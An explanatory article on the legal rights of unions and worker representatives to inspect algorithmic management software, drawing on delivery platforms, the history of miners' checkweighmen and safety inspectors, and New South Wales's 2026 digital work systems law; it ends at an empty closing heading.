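# Rights of worker representatives to inspect algorithmic systems in use at work

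## What does it mean to inspect an algorithmic system at work?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' tasks, such as allocating, timing, monitoring, scoring and paying work, or dismissing the people who do it. In some countries, unions, works councils and elected safety representatives have a legal right to find out how such software behaves. A firm's employees elect its works council, which has statutory rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. Some laws entitle representatives to little more than a written description of the software. Others let a union official enter the workplace and inspect it, and in February 2026 New South Wales passed the first Australian law that also lets the official require the employer's help.

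Inspecting software is harder to define than inspecting a scaffold or a forklift. Software often runs on another company's computers, staff can change its behaviour by changing a number, and some of what workers attribute to "the algorithm" may be done by a person in an office.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend on whether managers or workers are surveyed. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. This is a broad measure, since it includes software that only collects data about workers. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation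 of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a survey of workers and reports that 24% of EU workers had their schedules allocated automatically and 21% their tasks.

Both bodies count software without artificial intelligence as algorithmic management. A ten-line program that suspends anyone who misses three shifts is an example, and a law that covers only AI may not apply to it.

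### A delivery firm, taken apart

A food delivery firm might use software to offer jobs to riders, set the pay for each job and suspend riders' accounts. Suspension is the most serious of these, because people who find all their work through an app lose their job when they lose their account. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool for estimating the wages drivers lose when their accounts are deactivated, and it treats deactivation as firing by algorithm.

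The firm is imaginary, but its details come from two real companies, Meituan and Foodinho. Meituan is a Chinese company that delivers more than 60 million orders a day. Its engineers described its dispatch software in a journal article, *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). Foodinho is the Italian arm of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent inspectors there in 2022 and 2023, and its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* describes in some detail what they saw and what the company told them.

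The whole arrangement in use at a workplace is the deployed system, and it has layers.

The base of the system is usually one or more models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to past data. Glovo's explainer *Hi, this is Jarvis* (2020) describes machine learning that predicts delivery times and demand, and a separate mathematical procedure that matches orders to riders. Meituan's system includes a model trained on riders' past trips to predict their routes. Every 30 seconds, an optimiser uses those predictions to assign new orders across a whole city.

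The models work alongside rules that people wrote by hand. Glovo says it calculates pay like a taxi fare, with a base rate, an amount per kilometre and an amount for waiting, and that its operations team decides this structure. Another example is a rule that blocks an account when the rider's documents expire. Neither involves machine learning.

The settings are the numbers that the rules and the optimiser use, which staff can change without rewriting either. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score", which affected who could book working hours first. In Florence, the number of deliveries made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work in high-demand hours 17% and missed bookings 5%. Other cities used different percentages. High-demand hours were generally Saturday and Sunday dinner, so if a manager raised the 17%, taking weekend evenings off would lower a rider's score more.

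The system also needs input data, such as the rider's location, what customers clicked and how much battery the phone has left. Some of this data is about other people. Foodinho rescaled each part of a rider's score to the range in the city's fleet. If the worst rider had 4 and the best had 5, the software converted 4 to 0 and left 5 as it was. A rider on 4.2 would get 1, and that score could fall because colleagues improved.

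Logs are the stored record of inputs, outputs, versions and decision times. Even a simple count from a log needs someone to explain it. A Foodinho analyst, querying the platform in front of the inspectors, found 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones for 2022. The second figure is larger than the 36,545 riders the company counted as having made a delivery since the start of that year, so it presumably includes repeat blocks or unused accounts.

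Finally, the system includes the people who act on its outputs. At Foodinho, a rider suspected of misusing the platform got an email and had six days to answer. Staff read the answers, and a rider who didn't reply got a second email closing the account. It can be hard to separate what the software does from what staff do. After a rider died in a crash during a delivery in Florence in October 2022, an employee disabled his account by hand, and the software then sent him the standard deactivation message. The company called this human error, though it would be about as accurate to blame the rule that sent a message at every change of status.

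### Where the harm may sit

People who worry about such systems tend to ask about the model. Meituan's dispatcher shows why that can be the wrong place to look.

The dispatcher has to trade several aims against each other, among them punctual delivery and short trips for riders. It gives each aim a weight and adjusts the weights through the day. For each aim, the engineers take the average result from past data, add an offset, and use the sum as a target $U$. If the current result $f$ falls short, the gap $\delta = U - f$ is positive, and the next weight is

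$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \gamma \max(\delta, 0) + (1-\gamma)\,\eta_{\text{old}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the weight reacts. The offsets, Liang and colleagues write, can be tuned "to suit the preferences of decision makers".

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 90% of past orders arrived on time, 91% are arriving on time now, the old weight on punctuality is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. With an offset of two percentage points, the target is 92%, the gap is 0.01 and the new weight is 0.015. With an offset of five points, the target is 95%, the gap is 0.04 and the new weight is 0.03. Raising the offset from two points to five therefore doubles the weight of punctuality relative to everything else, including the distance riders have to cover, without anyone retraining a model or editing code.

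An inspector who obtained the model, or even the source code, would find the formula but could easily miss the value of five. A union whose members are running red lights wants to know that value, when it changed and who changed it.

A company could give a system like this a harmful target just by changing a setting, though none of this is evidence that Meituan did so. When Meituan tested the weighting scheme in five cities, the on-time rate rose by 0.33 percentage points and average travel distance fell by 0.92%, which looks good for riders too.

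### Told, consulted, handed data, or let in

Laws on this subject give four rather different rights, which are easy to confuse because they are all called transparency.

An information right requires the party that runs a system to tell others about it. The EU's Platform Work Directive is a prominent source of such duties. The weakness of this right is that the party running the system decides what the description says. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, first inspected Foodinho in 2019, the company's notice to riders did not mention automated processing, but the inspectors found software that scored riders and ranked them for access to working hours. The authority fined the company €2.6 million, according to its *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. A union relying only on the notice would not have known to ask about the scores.

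A right to be consulted, or the stronger right to refuse consent, gives representatives a say in whether and how the employer uses a system. This can be very valuable. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives could agree on the design of a new technology. The participants judged that the design kept the firm's productivity gains and improved workers' jobs. Milanez wants the method tested with more people, sectors and countries before anyone relies on the result. Even when representatives have agreed on a design, they still need a way to find out what the software did once it was in use.

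A right to obtain data gives the holder records rather than descriptions. It is usually exercised through an access request, in which a person uses data protection law to demand a copy of their data and information about its use. A rider can compare a year of trips and payments with what the company says about pay, and find a discrepancy that no description would reveal. But the company extracts the data, and one rider's file contains neither the offset nor anyone else's score.

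An inspection right is a right to examine the system or its records oneself. In New South Wales, union officials already had this right if they held an entry permit, which lets them enter workplaces over suspected breaches of safety law. *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, a page from the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, explains that the old right to inspect any work system also covers software, and that the 2026 Act added the power to require reasonable assistance. Without that power, an official could have the legal right to inspect a system but be unable to log in to it.

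Who holds a right to inspect matters as much as the right itself. The right to make access requests mostly belongs to the individual worker, while the right to be consulted belongs to representatives, who may or may not be able to bring in an expert. A state inspector can usually compel answers, but follows the state's priorities. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who hires them. Internal auditors come from inside the organisation, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no obligations to it. A union official is a third party by this definition but, unlike the auditor most people picture, is on the workers' side.

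### The ladder of access

The depth of access can vary enormously, whoever does the inspecting, as a real grievance helps to show. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reports that gig workers in India say orders slow down just as they approach the threshold for a bonus, and that they believe the platforms do this on purpose. Suppose riders at the imaginary delivery firm say the same, and a union official sets out to check.

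The official can begin with documents such as the pay policy, the list of allocation criteria and any risk assessment. A written rule about bonus progress would settle the matter, but a firm doing this deliberately would have reason not to write it down.

Oral explanation comes next. The official asks the operations manager whether the dispatcher takes bonus progress into account. The manager says no, but may be lying or mistaken.

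Logs are the first rung on the ladder that worker representatives can use to disprove what the manager says. With a record of every offer, they can compare riders who are one delivery short of the bonus with riders who are ten short, in the same district at the same hour. The hour must match because riders tend to get close to a daily bonus late in the evening, when customers have stopped ordering. A comparison that ignored the hour would show a slowdown that had nothing to do with the bonus.

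Test queries go further because the inspector picks the inputs. Black-box access is the ability to give a system inputs and see its outputs without seeing its workings. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least this much access because the evidence can be attributed to the system and the company need not reveal its code. Dispatch is harder to test this way because an optimiser that matches a whole city at once can't be queried about one rider in isolation. A proper test would have to replay a full batch of orders and riders and change only the distance to the bonus.

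The highest level is white-box access, the ability to examine code, settings or model weights (the learned numbers inside a model). With this access, the official or someone working for them could search for any place where bonus progress enters the calculation. AI auditors often use the term more narrowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, uses it only for access to a model's weights, architecture and internal activity, and classes source code, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access. The wider sense is more useful for workplace software because much of its behaviour comes from ordinary code and settings.

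Researchers disagree about how much access an inspection needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) states one position in its title. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the entire development process, but they concede that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended. That limit matters for the riders, who are alleging intent. It may matter less for a safety complaint, since a pattern of offers that makes people rush is dangerous whether or not anyone meant it.

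The Garante's inspectors took most of these steps over two days in July 2023 to find out what a value called "rating" meant in the Foodinho app. The company's representatives said they did not know. The inspectors found the value, alongside the excellence score, in the data passing between the app and the company's servers. They then opened the database and found a table of ratings calculated from customer feedback, with entries for riders in Italy. The company then said that those figures belonged to a way of working it did not use in Italy, and that the rating in the app was left over from an old version and fixed at 4.5 for everyone. To check this, the inspectors queried the live system, which returned 4.5.

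The system had looked more sinister to researchers who studied the app from outside. Privacy International's *Research finds Glovo uses hidden scoring system to evaluate couriers* summarises their conclusion that Glovo appeared to have a hidden score for its riders. They may or may not have found the same field. If they had, they were right that a number existed, but only someone with access to the servers could have found out that it was the same for everybody.

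An employer can only hand over the parts of a system that it holds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term "grey-box access" for the usual position of a company that runs another firm's model. The company has the logs, the instructions given to the model and the configuration, but not the weights or the training data. Foodinho was in a similar position because its Spanish parent owned the platform. When the Garante asked how many operators could see riders' data across borders, Foodinho replied that this was a matter for the parent. The material at the top rung may therefore be held by a different firm in another country. The employer would be more likely to have access to the offset in the punctuality example.

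### The inspector who can neither check nor trust

The union official is a non-expert, meaning someone with no technical training in software. But an experienced official may know much better than an engineer which shifts end in injuries and which riders have stopped taking breaks, and so may know what to look for. Managers don't always understand the software either. In the OECD survey, 27% of those who used algorithmic management tools said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions.

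The official is also an adversarial inspector, one whose interests oppose the employer's and who therefore does not take the employer's word. Both sides may still be acting in good faith. The employer has reasons to show as little as possible, some of them legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and other workers' privacy. The union has reasons to suspect sabotage even when an evening was simply quiet.

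A union official who inspects an algorithmic system doubts the company's answers but has to rely on them. Either problem would be manageable alone. A regulator's technician may distrust everything the company says but can query the database. A manager who asks her own IT department how the rota software works cannot check the answer but has no particular reason to doubt it. If the company says that "rating" is a harmless leftover fixed at 4.5, the union official would need to know that a live query could confirm this, and then need someone to run it. Under a power to require assistance, that person is likely to be an employee of the company under suspicion.

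## Has inspection by workers' own representatives worked before?

British coal miners in the 1850s were in much the same position as that union official. They were paid by the weight of the coal they sent to the surface, where the owner's agent weighed it while they were still underground. Some owners also refused to pay for any tub (the small wagon that carried the coal) that the agent declared badly filled, and their agents rejected a considerable share of tubs. The miners wanted their own representative at the scale, who became known as the checkweighman or check weigher.

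In 1860, after bitter disputes in South Yorkshire, Parliament let miners appoint a checkweighman to check the weighing of their coal. They could choose only someone who already worked at the pit, so the owner could sack him. An owner at Barnsley sacked a checkweighman called Normansell and barred him from the pit mouth, and the union spent two years in court getting him back. Other owners fenced off the weights so that the checkweighman couldn't see them clearly.

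### What the checkweighman could see

The *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887* required owners to pay miners for the actual weight of coal and to weigh it as near the pit mouth as was practicable. Section 13, in the Irish Statute Book, entitled the miners' checkweighman to examine and test the weighing machine and to check the tare (the weight of the empty tub). Owners who failed to provide proper facilities committed an offence unless they could prove they had done what they reasonably could. The Act also required a state inspector of weights and measures to test each mine's scales at least every six months. The *Coal Mines (Weighing of Minerals) Act, 1905* provided for the checkweighman to have a shelter from the weather, a desk, and enough weights to test the machine. In Scotland's shale mines, according to Scottish Shale's *Checkweighman*, the checkweighman wrote each miner's weights in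 his own book and agreed them with the owner's weigher.

The owner had to provide the shelter, desk and test weights, but the miners paid the checkweighman's wages. If a majority of the workers paid by weight had chosen him by ballot, the 1887 Act let him recover a share of his wages from all of them, including men who arrived after the vote. The owner therefore did not control the checkweighman's income. The job also suited people who were good with figures and hard to bully, and the unions recruited many of their officials from among the checkweighmen.

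The miners' checkweigher could record the weighing and tell any miner the result, but he could not interfere with it or hold up the mine. An owner who thought the checkweigher had exceeded these powers could ask a court to remove him. When an MP complained in 1923 that this was unequal, the minister replied that he knew of no reason to change it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

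Some owners in Lanarkshire refused to accept the man the miners had chosen and threatened to close the pits if the miners insisted on him. An MP complained in 1891 that Scotland's highest civil court had held this to be lawful (Hansard). An owner could also end everyone's contract and offer new ones on condition that they picked somebody else. In 1893 the government's chief law officer for Scotland conceded that existing law did not effectively secure the miners' right to choose (Hansard). Parliament made it an offence to influence the appointment by threats, bribes or notice of dismissal only in 1894, 34 years after miners first got the right, through an amending Act (Irish Statute Book).

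### Why a scale is easier to check than a pay formula

Getting the checkweighman to the scale was the hard part. Once there, he had a fairly simple sum to check. A miner's pay for one tub was

$$\text{pay} = r\,(G - T - D)$$

where $r$ is the agreed rate, $G$ the weight of the full tub, $T$ the tare and $D$ the deduction for stone and dirt. To check the machine that measured $G$, the checkweighman put a known weight on it. If a 56-pound weight read as 55, the miners were losing just under 2%, and he could know this without understanding how the machine worked. To check $T$, he weighed an empty tub.

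$D$ was harder, because two honest people can disagree about how much stone is in a tub. The 1887 Act let the owner's weigher and the checkweighman settle it between them. If they couldn't, a third person decided. Either the two sides agreed on that person or the chairman of a local court appointed one.

A scale's reading can be checked against a standard weight and doesn't depend on who filled the tub. The offset in a delivery firm's punctuality target can change between Friday and Saturday, and there is no comparable standard for testing it. An official might confirm that the offset is five percentage points and still not know whether that is too large.

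Parliament faced a milder version of this problem when it extended checkweighing to steelworks, docks, quarries and cement works, where employers often estimated weights instead of measuring them. The *Checkweighing in Various Industries Act, 1919* set different rules for each trade. If a steelmaker calculated weight from the capacity of its moulds, the workers could demand regular tests of the moulds. Quarrymen could pick a wagon and have it weighed full and empty, so the employer couldn't prepare one for the test. Dockers received a certificate of the ship's total cargo and, if they doubted it, could send a representative to read the books it was based on and ask for explanations.

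The Act also required stevedores, employers who loaded ships under contract, to hand over a signed statement from each client of the quantities the client had paid for. Anyone who falsified the books risked two years in prison, and a workers' representative who leaked a trade secret risked six months.

Lancashire's cotton unions had to check wage calculations much closer to a modern pay formula. A spinner's earnings depended on the speed of the machine, the number of spindles and several other things, and the printed list of rates for Bolton ran to 85 pages. Few spinners could work out their own pay from it. The weavers' union began choosing its secretaries by competitive examination in 1861, and the spinners copied the practice.

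In the 1895 exam paper for Bolton, candidates had to use the week's hours, the stoppages and the machine's speed to calculate the rate that would produce a given wage. They then took an oral examination in which the examiners played employers and tried to rattle them. Thirteen men entered, and their marks ranged from 195 to 630 out of 800. When earnings at a mill fell, an expert from each side visited and they worked out the cause together.

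Workers' representatives have monitored the use of complicated formulas before, but they had the whole formula in print and could afford to hire someone skilled at arithmetic.

### Inspecting the mine itself

Miners had checkweighmen to protect their pay, but they also wanted to send their own people to look for gas and bad roofs. These people were called workmen's inspectors in Britain and check inspectors in Australia. New South Wales put them into law in May 1876, according to *Guardians of Mine Safety*, an anniversary piece by the Mining and Energy Union, which now represents the state's miners. *Voice and resistance* (2019), a less partisan academic history covering Australia and New Zealand up to 1925, concludes that check inspectors helped to safeguard miners and improved the oversight of mines, despite strong opposition from owners and conservative governments.

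British miners had a right of inspection under section 16 of the Coal Mines Act 1911, but they used it very unevenly. Inspections nationally rose from 2,547 in 1928 to 3,631 in 1930, of which Lancashire accounted for 10 and 11 (Hansard, 1932). In 1936, workmen's inspectors made 2,327 inspections in Durham, 1,210 in South Wales and 32 in Lancashire (Hansard, 1937). When an MP asked the minister in 1938 whether he had tried to stimulate more interest, the minister replied that other people ought to do that, since the inspections were "permissive" (Hansard, 1938). The obvious guess is that Durham did so many more inspections than Lancashire because its union was stronger and had more money. One MP had already suggested making the coal companies pay for inspections.

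The *Mines and Quarries Act 1954*, as it stood in 1991, gave workers' representatives broader inspection rights than most current laws on workplace software do. Unions representing a majority of the workforce could appoint a panel of people with at least five years' practical experience. Once a month, two panel members, at least one of whom worked at the mine, could inspect every part of it. They could bring advisers and read any document that the Act required the mine to keep. Everyone employed there had to give them the help they needed, within the limits of that person's own job. The manager could accompany them. They then wrote and signed a report. One copy went to the state inspector, and another was displayed at the mine for 24 hours.

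Reports by workmen's inspectors could reach the minister, as one from Gresford colliery in Wales did (Hansard, 1939). In May 1939 inspectors found inflammable gas at the colliery, where an explosion had killed 266 men five years earlier. They recorded that shot-firing, the use of explosives to break up the coal, was in progress on the adjoining face.

But a signed report can also help the employer. A New Zealand mine manager answered complaints about bad air by producing books signed by check inspectors as proof that the men had been satisfied with the ventilation. An employer might be able to use the same defence if a union official signs off software after a demonstration the official couldn't really follow.

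Walters and Quinlan (2019) report in *Representing workers on occupational safety and health* that many countries extended worker representation beyond mining in the 1970s, and that commentators largely overlooked its mining origins. Britain did this through the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977. Such laws usually let safety representatives raise problems with the employer, investigate them and inspect the workplace, and in some countries representatives can also stop dangerous work.

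Most worker representatives with inspection rights inspect the firm that employs them. Sweden's regional safety representatives are an exception, because they act for workers in small firms and enter workplaces other than their own employer's. Entry permit holders in New South Wales are in a similar position. Because neither group works for the firms it inspects, those firms cannot sack them.

### Hostile inspectors in Queensland

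Employers often worry that a union inspector will use safety powers to win other disputes. Queensland's coal mines are a good place to check, because relations between the companies and the miners' union are openly hostile. In *Safeguarding Workers* (2016), Walters, Johnstone and colleagues analysed 1,165 inspection reports that union representatives and government inspectors wrote about 19 of the state's mines between 1984 and 2013. They also interviewed 24 people.

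Queensland mines have two tiers of worker representative. Workers at each mine elect up to two site representatives from among its experienced miners. The union also appoints and pays up to three full-time industry representatives, who can enter mines, copy safety documents and require reasonable help from whoever is in charge. Both can stop work, but the law forbids them to impede production unnecessarily or to use their powers for anything except safety.

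The industry representatives stopped work in 5% of their reports, compared with 2% for government inspectors. All but one of their stop-work orders cited a hazard that could kill. They used milder formal notices less often than government inspectors did, in 8% of reports compared with 24%. Managers referred a few of the representatives' notices to the government inspectorate, and the researchers found no sign that it had judged any of them improper. One site representative said he had stopped work about four times in eight years.

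A 1999 law required mines to keep documented safety systems, and industry representatives said they spent up to half of a visit on the paperwork. In 12% of their site reports, these representatives, whose interests were opposed to the company's, examined whether the documents matched what happened in the mine. Government inspectors did so in 4% of theirs. This is the check that matters most for software, where the company's description may be all an official gets to see.

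The site representatives relied heavily on the full-time ones. "Without them we can't survive", one said. A government inspector also had to come and look if a representative thought a mine's safety system was inadequate and management didn't respond satisfactorily. In practice the inspectorate supported site representatives less reliably than this suggests, since only a third of its reports mentioned one being present.

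Even in a strongly unionised industry, some workers were afraid of being seen making complaints, so they took them to representatives outside work. Contract workers were the most afraid. One representative described people queuing to talk to him in the evening when he sat down to dinner. This suggests that workers need protection from reprisals and that their representatives need paid time to hear complaints.

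Earlier research had linked the success of safety representatives to support from managers. *Cooperation or resistance?* (Walters, Quinlan and colleagues, 2016) found little evidence of that support in Queensland. Strong legal powers and a strong union may partly make up for its absence. But the union in Queensland was very strong, and estimated that at least 98% of workers were members at 11 of the 19 mines. Many delivery firms don't have membership that high. The union also funded *Safeguarding Workers* and supplied the inspection reports.

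### Fewer injuries, or fewer records?

The Queensland study could show what representatives did but not whether fewer people got hurt. Walters and colleagues cite several other studies that link safety representatives to lower injury rates. In the best-known British one, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) found that factories with a joint safety committee whose worker members all came from the unions had fewer injuries than those where management decided alone. Studies of American coal mines also show a strong association between unions and lower injury rates.

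None of these researchers could assign representatives to workplaces at random, so selection effects may explain part of the difference and could bias the results in either direction. People in dangerous jobs have more reason to organise, which would make representatives look useless or even harmful. Big, orderly firms are more likely to have a safety committee and may be safer anyway, which would make representatives look more effective than they are. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but not for differences they haven't measured, such as how careful managers are.

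Under-reporting is just as awkward. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records half of them. A new representative then gets real injuries down to 80 and persuades people to report three-quarters of them. The factory now records 60 injuries instead of 50, an apparent rise of 20% when the true number has fallen by 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

Morantz (2013) found a similar pattern in American coal mines, where unionised mines had fewer deaths and traumatic injuries but reported more injuries of other kinds. Deaths are probably the better guide because they are hard to leave out of the records, but they are rare enough to make any estimate imprecise. Unions also bargain, train people and back those who refuse dangerous work, so even a perfect estimate of their effect on deaths would not isolate the effect of inspection.

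Part of the benefit may come through government inspectors. Weil (1991) studied the enforcement of American safety law and found that government inspectors were more likely to visit unionised factories and inspected them more thoroughly. This suggests that a representative who can't prove a breach may still help by bringing in an inspector with stronger powers. However, Weil measured enforcement, and more inspections don't necessarily make a factory safer.

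The effect of training is harder to judge, because the places that train representatives well also tend to give them strong powers and support. Queensland's site representatives must be experienced miners with qualifications in risk management, investigation and communication. For safety representatives in other industries, *Best Practice Review* (2025), by Australia's union federation, the ACTU, proposes a right to at least five days of training in each of their first three years. Miners start such training already able to recognise a bad roof, but a delivery rider who becomes a representative will know a lot about the shifts and very little about the software.

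## What may a union official inspect under the New South Wales law of 2026?

The rough idea behind the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 is that a union official may manage without technical training if the firm has to supply someone who has it. No official could use the power to require this help in mid-2026, because SafeWork NSW was still consulting on the guidelines it had to publish first.

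An official must hold an entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission, a tribunal for disputes between employers and unions. Applicants must complete training in safety law and the rules of entry, but they don't need training in software. The permit system comes from the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, which covers all kinds of workplaces. The 2026 Act is a few pages of amendments to the 2011 Act.

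### The duties a firm can breach

Permit holders can enter only over a suspected breach, so what they may inspect depends on what the law requires of the firm.

The duties fall on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a broader term than "employer". SafeWork NSW's summary of the law, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, explains that such a person owes a duty to the workers it engages and to workers whose activities it influences or directs. A delivery platform that treats its riders as independent contractors still owes them this duty.

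The Act's full definition of a digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This is broad enough to include simple programs that use no AI. A government bill from August 2025 also listed "software", but the government had dropped the word by November, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*. The omission probably matters little, since it is hard to think of software that allocates work without an algorithm.

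More awkwardly, the definition lists kinds of technology but leaves out the settings, input data, logs and staff that make up the rest of a deployed system. A union would argue that the offset in a delivery firm's punctuality target is part of the algorithm, but the firm might reply that it is a business decision someone entered into the algorithm.

The Act creates two duties. The first, in section 19(3)(c1), adds digital work systems to the general duty of care, so a firm must ensure that its use of them does not put workers' health and safety at risk. This covers monitoring, scoring and automated suspension as well as dispatch. The second, in section 21A, covers only the allocation of work. Both apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a firm must weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the available ways of reducing it and what they cost.

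Section 21A also requires the firm to consider whether allocating work by such a system creates any of four risks, which appear in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026):

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics to assess and track workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discriminatory practices or decision-making

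The first version of the bill lacked the word "unlawful", and adding it considerably narrowed the fourth risk, discrimination. Hamilton Locke mentions reports that gig companies favour workers on longer shifts. A dispatch system that did so would treat other riders worse but would rarely break discrimination law. A union would do better to argue that the practice rewards people for riding while exhausted, which brings it under the workload risk.

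Hamilton Locke also points out that the general duty of care already covered risks from software. The new duties are still useful to a union official, who needs a specific breach to suspect. The duty to consider the four risks is especially convenient because the official can check it without technical skill or opening the software, by asking to see the firm's assessment of the dispatcher. If the firm has no assessment, or wrote it after the riders complained, that is an important finding.

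### Old rights and new help

Under the 2011 Act, a union official with an entry permit must reasonably suspect a breach before entering a workplace. The official can then inspect any work system, equipment or other thing relevant to the suspected breach, and talk to the workers affected. The official can also read and copy directly relevant documents if the firm keeps them at the workplace or can open them from a computer there.

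The state widened these rights shortly before it passed the digital law. Greenwood's *Recent Changes Made to the Rights of WHS Entry Permit Holders*, a guide for members of the employers' organisation Business NSW, lists the changes. Since 13 October 2025, permit holders have also been able to take measurements, run tests, and take photos and videos, provided these are directly relevant to the suspected breach. If they suspect a second breach while on site, they can use their rights to investigate that too.

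SafeWork NSW reads "any work system" as including software, so on that reading union officials could already inspect it. The 2026 law adds only the power, in section 118(1)(a1), to require "reasonable assistance to access and inspect" a system relevant to the suspected breach.

SafeWork's view is only the regulator's reading, and a firm could contest it before the Commission. The firm might argue that Parliament is unlikely to have attached notice periods and guidelines to the new power if officials could already inspect the same software without them. A union has a stronger case under the old right to documents, which mentions computers. A log of job offers or an exported page of settings is probably a document. A union that doesn't want to wait for the guidelines could learn a fair amount by asking for those, though the firm has no obvious duty to create a record that doesn't exist.

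Neither Act defines "reasonable assistance". It must at least include logging in. It might also include explaining each setting, exporting a month of job offers in a usable format, or replaying a Friday evening's orders with one number changed. Replaying orders would take an engineer some time, and a small firm that rents its rostering software may not have one. Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026), another law firm's commentary, interprets the power as broad enough to cover emails.

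The new clause also doesn't mention outside experts. British mining law let workers' inspectors bring advisers, but a union official in New South Wales who wanted to bring a data analyst would have to rely on the guidelines or the firm's goodwill.

### An entry at the delivery firm

Suppose the imaginary delivery firm raised its punctuality offset from two percentage points to five in March. Riders notice more pressure from the app, and three of them crash in April. The riders complain to their union, whose official has a permit but doesn't know that the offset exists.

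The official first needs a reasonable suspicion, which is well short of proof. Three crashes, and screenshots showing that the app allows less time for the same trips than it did in February, would probably be enough. The riders' other complaint, that orders dry up just before they reach a bonus, would not be enough by itself, because it concerns pay and the Act covers safety. She could perhaps argue that the slowdown in orders keeps tired riders on the road for another hour, but then she could ask only for material relevant to fatigue.

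The official must give the firm at least 48 hours' and no more than 14 days' notice, although the 2011 Act requires no advance notice for most safety entries. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, notes that she must also enter during business hours. If the firm's riders are busiest at dinner time, its office may be shut when the dispatcher is doing what she wants to see.

An official's choice of which address to enter could cause trouble. The 2011 Act, at least as it stood in August 2025, lets a union official enter a workplace over a breach that affects people who work there. Riders work in the street and may never visit the office where staff run the dispatcher, so a firm could try to keep the official out by arguing that no rider works in that office. Warehouses don't raise this problem, because the workers and the screens are in the same building. It would be odd if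 the law didn't work at food delivery companies, which ministers cited most often to justify it, but the Commission may have to settle the point.

If the official gets in, a manager logs in and shows her the dispatcher's map, which looks impressive but gives her no useful information. She asks what changed in March, which is a better question than how the system works because it has a short answer that can be checked against the firm's records. The manager finds the settings page and its history, which shows that the offset went from two to five on 14 March and who changed it. She photographs the screen. She then asks for the assessment of workload risks that section 21A requires, and the manager can't find one that mentions the change.

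She now has good evidence that the firm failed to consider a risk. It is much harder to tell whether five points is dangerous. To find out, she would need records of job offers and delivery times from before and after 14 March, and someone to compare them. She would also have to argue that producing those records was reasonable assistance.

The visit could also fail without anyone lying. If the manager has never heard of the offset, he will show her only the pages he knows about. If the dispatcher belongs to a parent company in Spain, as Foodinho's did, he may be unable to open the settings. The duty to assist falls on the business responsible for the workers, and how hard it must press its parent or supplier depends on what counts as reasonable. The 2011 Act separately lets permit holders enter another firm's premises, after giving notice, to read relevant documents. This could help with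 a software supplier in Sydney but not with one in Barcelona.

Whatever she finds, she can't order the firm to put the offset back. A permit holder in New South Wales can only warn people of a serious risk, raise the matter with the firm and take it to SafeWork, whereas the union's representatives in Queensland's coal mines can stop dangerous work. In the next pay negotiation, she also has to be careful about using what she saw, because the 2011 Act restricts using information from an entry for unrelated purposes.

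### What happens if the firm says no

A firm does not have to help a union official if doing so would break a Commonwealth or state law. The most likely example is privacy law, since a dispatcher's logs contain the names, locations and ratings of people who have nothing to do with the complaint. The firm could often hide those columns and show the official the rest. Trade secrecy is not a listed ground for refusing, and neither is a supplier's confidentiality clause, because a contract is not a law. A firm might still claim that the clause gave it a reasonable excuse to refuse.

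According to the explanatory note to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025), the maximum penalty for refusing is 121 penalty units for an individual and 607 for a company. A penalty unit is an amount of money that the state raises each year, so that Parliament doesn't have to rewrite every fine. For safety offences in 2026–27 it is A$128.36, according to Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional comparison table maximum monetary penalties* (2026). The maximum fine for a company is therefore

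$$607 \times 128.36 \approx \text{A\$}77{,}914$$

and for an individual about A$15,531.

This is a small sum for a large platform. Hamilton Locke puts the maximum for a company's worst breaches of its safety duties at A$11,150,183, about 143 times as much. That maximum applies to gross negligence or recklessness, and very few cases would come near it. Even so, a firm that thought its settings history would support a prosecution might decide that refusing was cheaper. The main drawback of refusing is that it would give the union an excellent reason to call in a state inspector, who has stronger powers.

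Most disputes will probably be about how much help is reasonable. Either side can ask a SafeWork inspector to help resolve the matter, but the inspector's opinion doesn't bind them. The Commission can make a binding decision, and section 142 allows it to deal with a dispute over entry "in any manner the Commission thinks fit". It could presumably order a firm to export the logs or confine an official to two screens.

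Unions and employers already bring disputes over safety entry to the Commission. The Australian Payroll Association reports a recent case in which the manufacturing workers' union and the meat company Primo Foods each brought proceedings against the other, and the Commission examined in detail what permit holders may do. Similar decisions about software will matter as much as the guidelines, because so much in the Act depends on what counts as "reasonable".

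### Waiting for the guidelines

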